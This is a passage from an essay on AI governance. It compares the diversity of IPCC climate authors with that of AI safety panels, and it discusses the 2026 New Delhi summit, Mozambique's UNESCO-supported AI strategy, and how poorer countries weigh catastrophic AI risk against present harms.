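The AIDS dissidents contradicted about two decades of evidence, including controlled trials, whereas an AI researcher who doubts that people will lose control of AI belongs to a large and respectable part of the profession. A government that listens to such a researcher is not in denial, but it may have chosen its experts for the same reasons Mbeki did.

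### Who writes the climate assessments

Climate scientists have tried to avoid appearing to represent only rich countries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses climate research for governments. About 100 people wrote its first report, published in 1990. According to *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023), almost 30 per cent of them were from the United States and 11 per cent were from the global south, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. By the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, the global south's share had reached 38 per cent.

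IPCC rules account for some of this change. Each author team should have at least one member from a developing country, and normally two or more. IPCC staff look for people to fill the gaps. For the seventh assessment, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 experts and reported that 51 per cent came from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 44 per cent in the sixth.

The result looks less impressive if we count authors by where they work. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) puts the global south's share of the new authors at 42 per cent on that basis. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens among them, for example, work for institutions in other countries. Officials in Delhi are less likely to know an Indian scientist who works in London, though she may understand India very well.

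The poorest countries have gained least. Standring reports in *Participant Diversity* that low and lower-middle income countries, home to about half the world's people, supplied only 14 per cent of authors for the sixth assessment. He adds that many authors counted as southern built their careers in northern academic networks. Most candidates also need a nomination from their government, and Standring told Tandon that in some countries "you have to be 'friendly' to the government" to get one.

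A country with few experts can also overwork them. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* quotes a climate specialist who says governments with small teams often ask the same people to write IPCC reports and review them. One response is to train more people. ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence* describes a programme that selected 57 early-career scientists from 28 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania to work on the seventh assessment. The programme may be more useful than the quotas, because these scientists could later explain the findings to their own governments.

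It is hard to say how much the wider authorship has helped persuade anyone. One IPCC contributor quoted by Standring thought half a dozen white European men could write a good report on climate change, but that it would have a fraction of the impact. That seems plausible, though nobody has tested it. Having plenty of IPCC authors did not stop the parties in the United States from dividing over climate change.

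### What a shortage of experts can lead to

These cases suggest three risks for a country with few AI experts.

A country with few experts in the network may have nobody to interpret a warning. If Britain's AI Security Institute reports that a new model can break into a common type of software, a ministry elsewhere needs someone who knows which of its systems run that software and whether the test resembles a real attack on them. Foreign test results can also be a poor guide to local dangers. Bengio and colleagues noted in their October 2025 update that most evaluations use only English, which limits what anyone can conclude about a model's performance in other languages.

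A country with few experts in the network may import rules that do not fit. Most of the American and British proposals target companies that develop advanced models. A country with no such company could copy one of these laws and have nobody to apply it to, while its hospitals and ministries kept buying foreign AI systems that no one had checked. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports that at a meeting in India in February 2026, speakers from Brazil, India and elsewhere in the global south rejected the idea that countries can simply transplant safety frameworks from the north. Many Pacific island countries, for instance, still have no data protection framework to build on.

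A government with few local experts may also reject warnings about AI as foreign. The warnings come mainly from rich countries, and some from companies that sell AI. A government that hopes to use AI to catch up economically could easily see limits on it as a way of keeping the country behind, much as Algeria's leaders once saw pollution control. Local experts can interpret a warning or adapt a rule, but they cannot make a president trust them, as South Africa's doctors found.

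### Who sits on the AI panels

According to a British government notice, the national members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel represent the 30 countries that Britain invited to its 2023 summit, and they are supposed to promote the findings at home. Britain's choice of guests therefore largely determined which governments would have a direct link to the report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) gives a later list of 29 countries, which includes Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda but not the United States.

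Panel members give technical feedback, but other people write the text. The October 2025 update lists the institutions where those writers worked, all of which are in Europe or North America.

| Body | How members are counted | From Africa | From Latin America and the Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel of the 2026 report | 29 countries named | 3 | 3 |
| Senior advisers to the October 2025 update | 23 people, by employer | 0 | 2 |
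| Writing group of the October 2025 update | 15 people with a listed employer | 0 | 0 |
| Steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus | 14 people, by employer | 0 | 0 |
| United Nations scientific panel on AI | 40 people, by nationality | At least 8 | At least 4 |

The core of the network extends beyond the West. The steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has five members from Chinese institutions, three from Singaporean institutions and six from North American institutions. None works for an institution in India, the world's most populous country.

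The United Nations panel is much more varied than the International AI Safety Report's panel. The UN secretary-general proposed its 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years from February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. They include people from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Senegal and Uganda, which have no seat on the report's panel.

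As with the climate authors, nationality is only part of what we need to know. The UN's *Panel Members* shows that the Ethiopian member runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and that a French member leads AI research at Google DeepMind. A Microsoft researcher who lives in Kenya may be a useful contact for East African officials, but if they want advice on regulating Microsoft, they will also need to ask someone else.

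Governments with AI safety institutes also have their own network, which began in November 2024 with ten members. Kenya was the only African member, and there were none from Latin America. Membership gives a small institute colleagues abroad to consult about problems it cannot solve. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement". Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026), an account of a session at the Indian summit, reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall attributed the change to political preferences.

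Countries are also building up their own AI research, though unevenly. *Connected, but on whose terms?* (Steinert, Reyes-González and Tavares, 2026) examines international co-authorship among AI researchers in 185 countries from 2015 to 2024. India became much more active, Saudi Arabia joined the leading group, and Singapore became a gateway for South-East Asia. But many countries still had few partners to choose from and little continuity in their research. Steinert and colleagues conclude that a country can join the global research system without gaining much ability to do or evaluate research itself, an ability a ministry needs if it wants to check a foreign company's claims.

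### What the Indian summit kept and dropped

The series of summits that began as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 became the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India's was the first in a developing country. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants in New Delhi, compared with 100 at Bletchley.

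The Indian government kept the gathering of political leaders and company bosses and opened the event to the public for the first time. It promoted "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on, and the idea that middle powers could reshape the world's AI order. Alanoca and Okolo think the event continued a shift that began in Paris, away from safety and governance and towards innovation and national champions. Discussion of safety continued, but much of it took place at events outside the main programme, such as AI Safety Connect and the Global South AI Research Colloquium.

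They also criticise the summit for leaving people out. Civil society groups had no part in the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. The dates coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Hall complained that the summit was too big and had too little real debate, and that almost all the leaders and company bosses who spoke the day before her session were men.

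The summit let far more people from poorer countries take part, but it gave them little chance to question the people who build advanced AI. Bletchley had put catastrophic risk at the centre of its agenda but had very few guests. The emphasis on sovereignty could still help, because a government that really wants control over its AI systems will need people who can inspect them. Alanoca and Okolo warn that sovereignty becomes little more than a marketing opportunity for vendors if governments build essential services on closed systems they cannot audit.

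### Who advises Mozambique

Mozambique shows how a government with few specialists gets advice. Lourino Chemane, who chairs the board of the country's National Institute of Information and Communication Technology, is leading work on its national AI strategy. At a session covered by Digital Watch, he said that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was supporting the drafting. The team's leading expert was Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden who also co-hosted the session. Other UNESCO experts were contributing, and Mozambique was one of the countries piloting UNESCO's principles on the ethics of AI.

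Chemane described safety as "the protection of people, not only systems". He wanted lawyers, social scientists, teachers and affected communities to help write the policy, and he was especially concerned about women, children and young people. Mozambique had just adopted rules for data centres and cloud computing, which he considered essential to its sovereignty, and was revising its cyber security strategy because AI was already causing problems there. He did not mention loss of control or AI-assisted weapons.

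This resembles the process Haas described. Officials faced a new subject, turned to a network of experts, and adopted much of its view of the problem. But the network that reached Mozambique through UNESCO works mainly on the ethics and social effects of AI. Dignum said in opening the session that technical work such as alignment and red-teaming matters, but that discussions of safety rely on it too much. If the leading expert had come from the British institute, Mozambique's strategy would probably have focused more on biological weapons and less on social protection.

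The arrangement seems to avoid some of the risks. Mozambican officials are leading the work and have adapted it to their own concerns, so the strategy is less likely to look imposed from abroad. The arrangement would help less if a warning about a dangerous new model arrived next month, because advice on writing a strategy does not give a government a team that can evaluate the warning.

### Whether catastrophic risk is a rich country's priority

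At the meeting that Tewari and Hickok describe, many participants, particularly those from the global south, said that safety is primarily about harms already happening, such as discrimination, misinformation and the loss of trust in institutions. They worried that too much emphasis on the most advanced models would lead governments to overlook these harms. At the summit itself, the Indian researcher and activist Jibu Elias spoke of data centres that use up groundwater in dry regions and of tribal communities whose languages the main AI systems do not cover.

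The argument that work on catastrophic risk draws attention away from present harms is strongest in countries with few AI experts. If a ministry has three people who understand AI, assigning one of them to study human extinction takes up a third of its expertise. The United States can fund research on both present harms and future catastrophes, although critics doubt that Congress can attend to both.

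Catastrophic risk is more accurately called the priority of a network based mainly in rich countries than the priority of those countries as a whole. In the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, people in the United States and Britain also ranked AI below several other problems. The network has had to work hard to interest rich countries' governments.

The opposing argument is that poorer countries would suffer from an AI catastrophe they had no part in causing. A pandemic engineered with AI would cross borders, and it would probably kill a larger share of people where there are fewer hospitals. Cyberattacks can reach any country that uses widely used software. Most of the past decade's wars took place in poorer countries, so armies may well use autonomous weapons there first. Yet these countries do not host the leading developers or control the supply of advanced chips, and their governments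 have very little influence over what gets built.

A government can accept both arguments, because one is about how to use its few experts and the other is about who makes the decisions. It could assign its own staff to current harms and use its votes in international bodies to press the countries that host AI companies for testing and disclosure. Small island states did something similar in the climate talks, where they campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C. They got that goal into the Paris Agreement but could not compel large emitters to meet it, just as poorer countries could not compel the United States or China to slow down AI. The islands also had some experts of their own. The University of the West Indies has seven authors in the IPCC's seventh assessment, more than Oxford.

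Poorer countries may not want the same things from AI as the network does. Many hope AI will bring better medical advice or faster growth, and a general halt would delay those benefits for people who have few alternatives. Disclosure requirements are easier to support. At the session in New Delhi, Sara Hooker, a co-founder of Adaption Labs, proposed that developers be required to report which languages their models cover and what they have not tested for. A health ministry could use that information to decide whether a chatbot is safe for patients, and a security agency could see whether anyone had tested that the same chatbot refuses to help make a weapon when asked in Portuguese.
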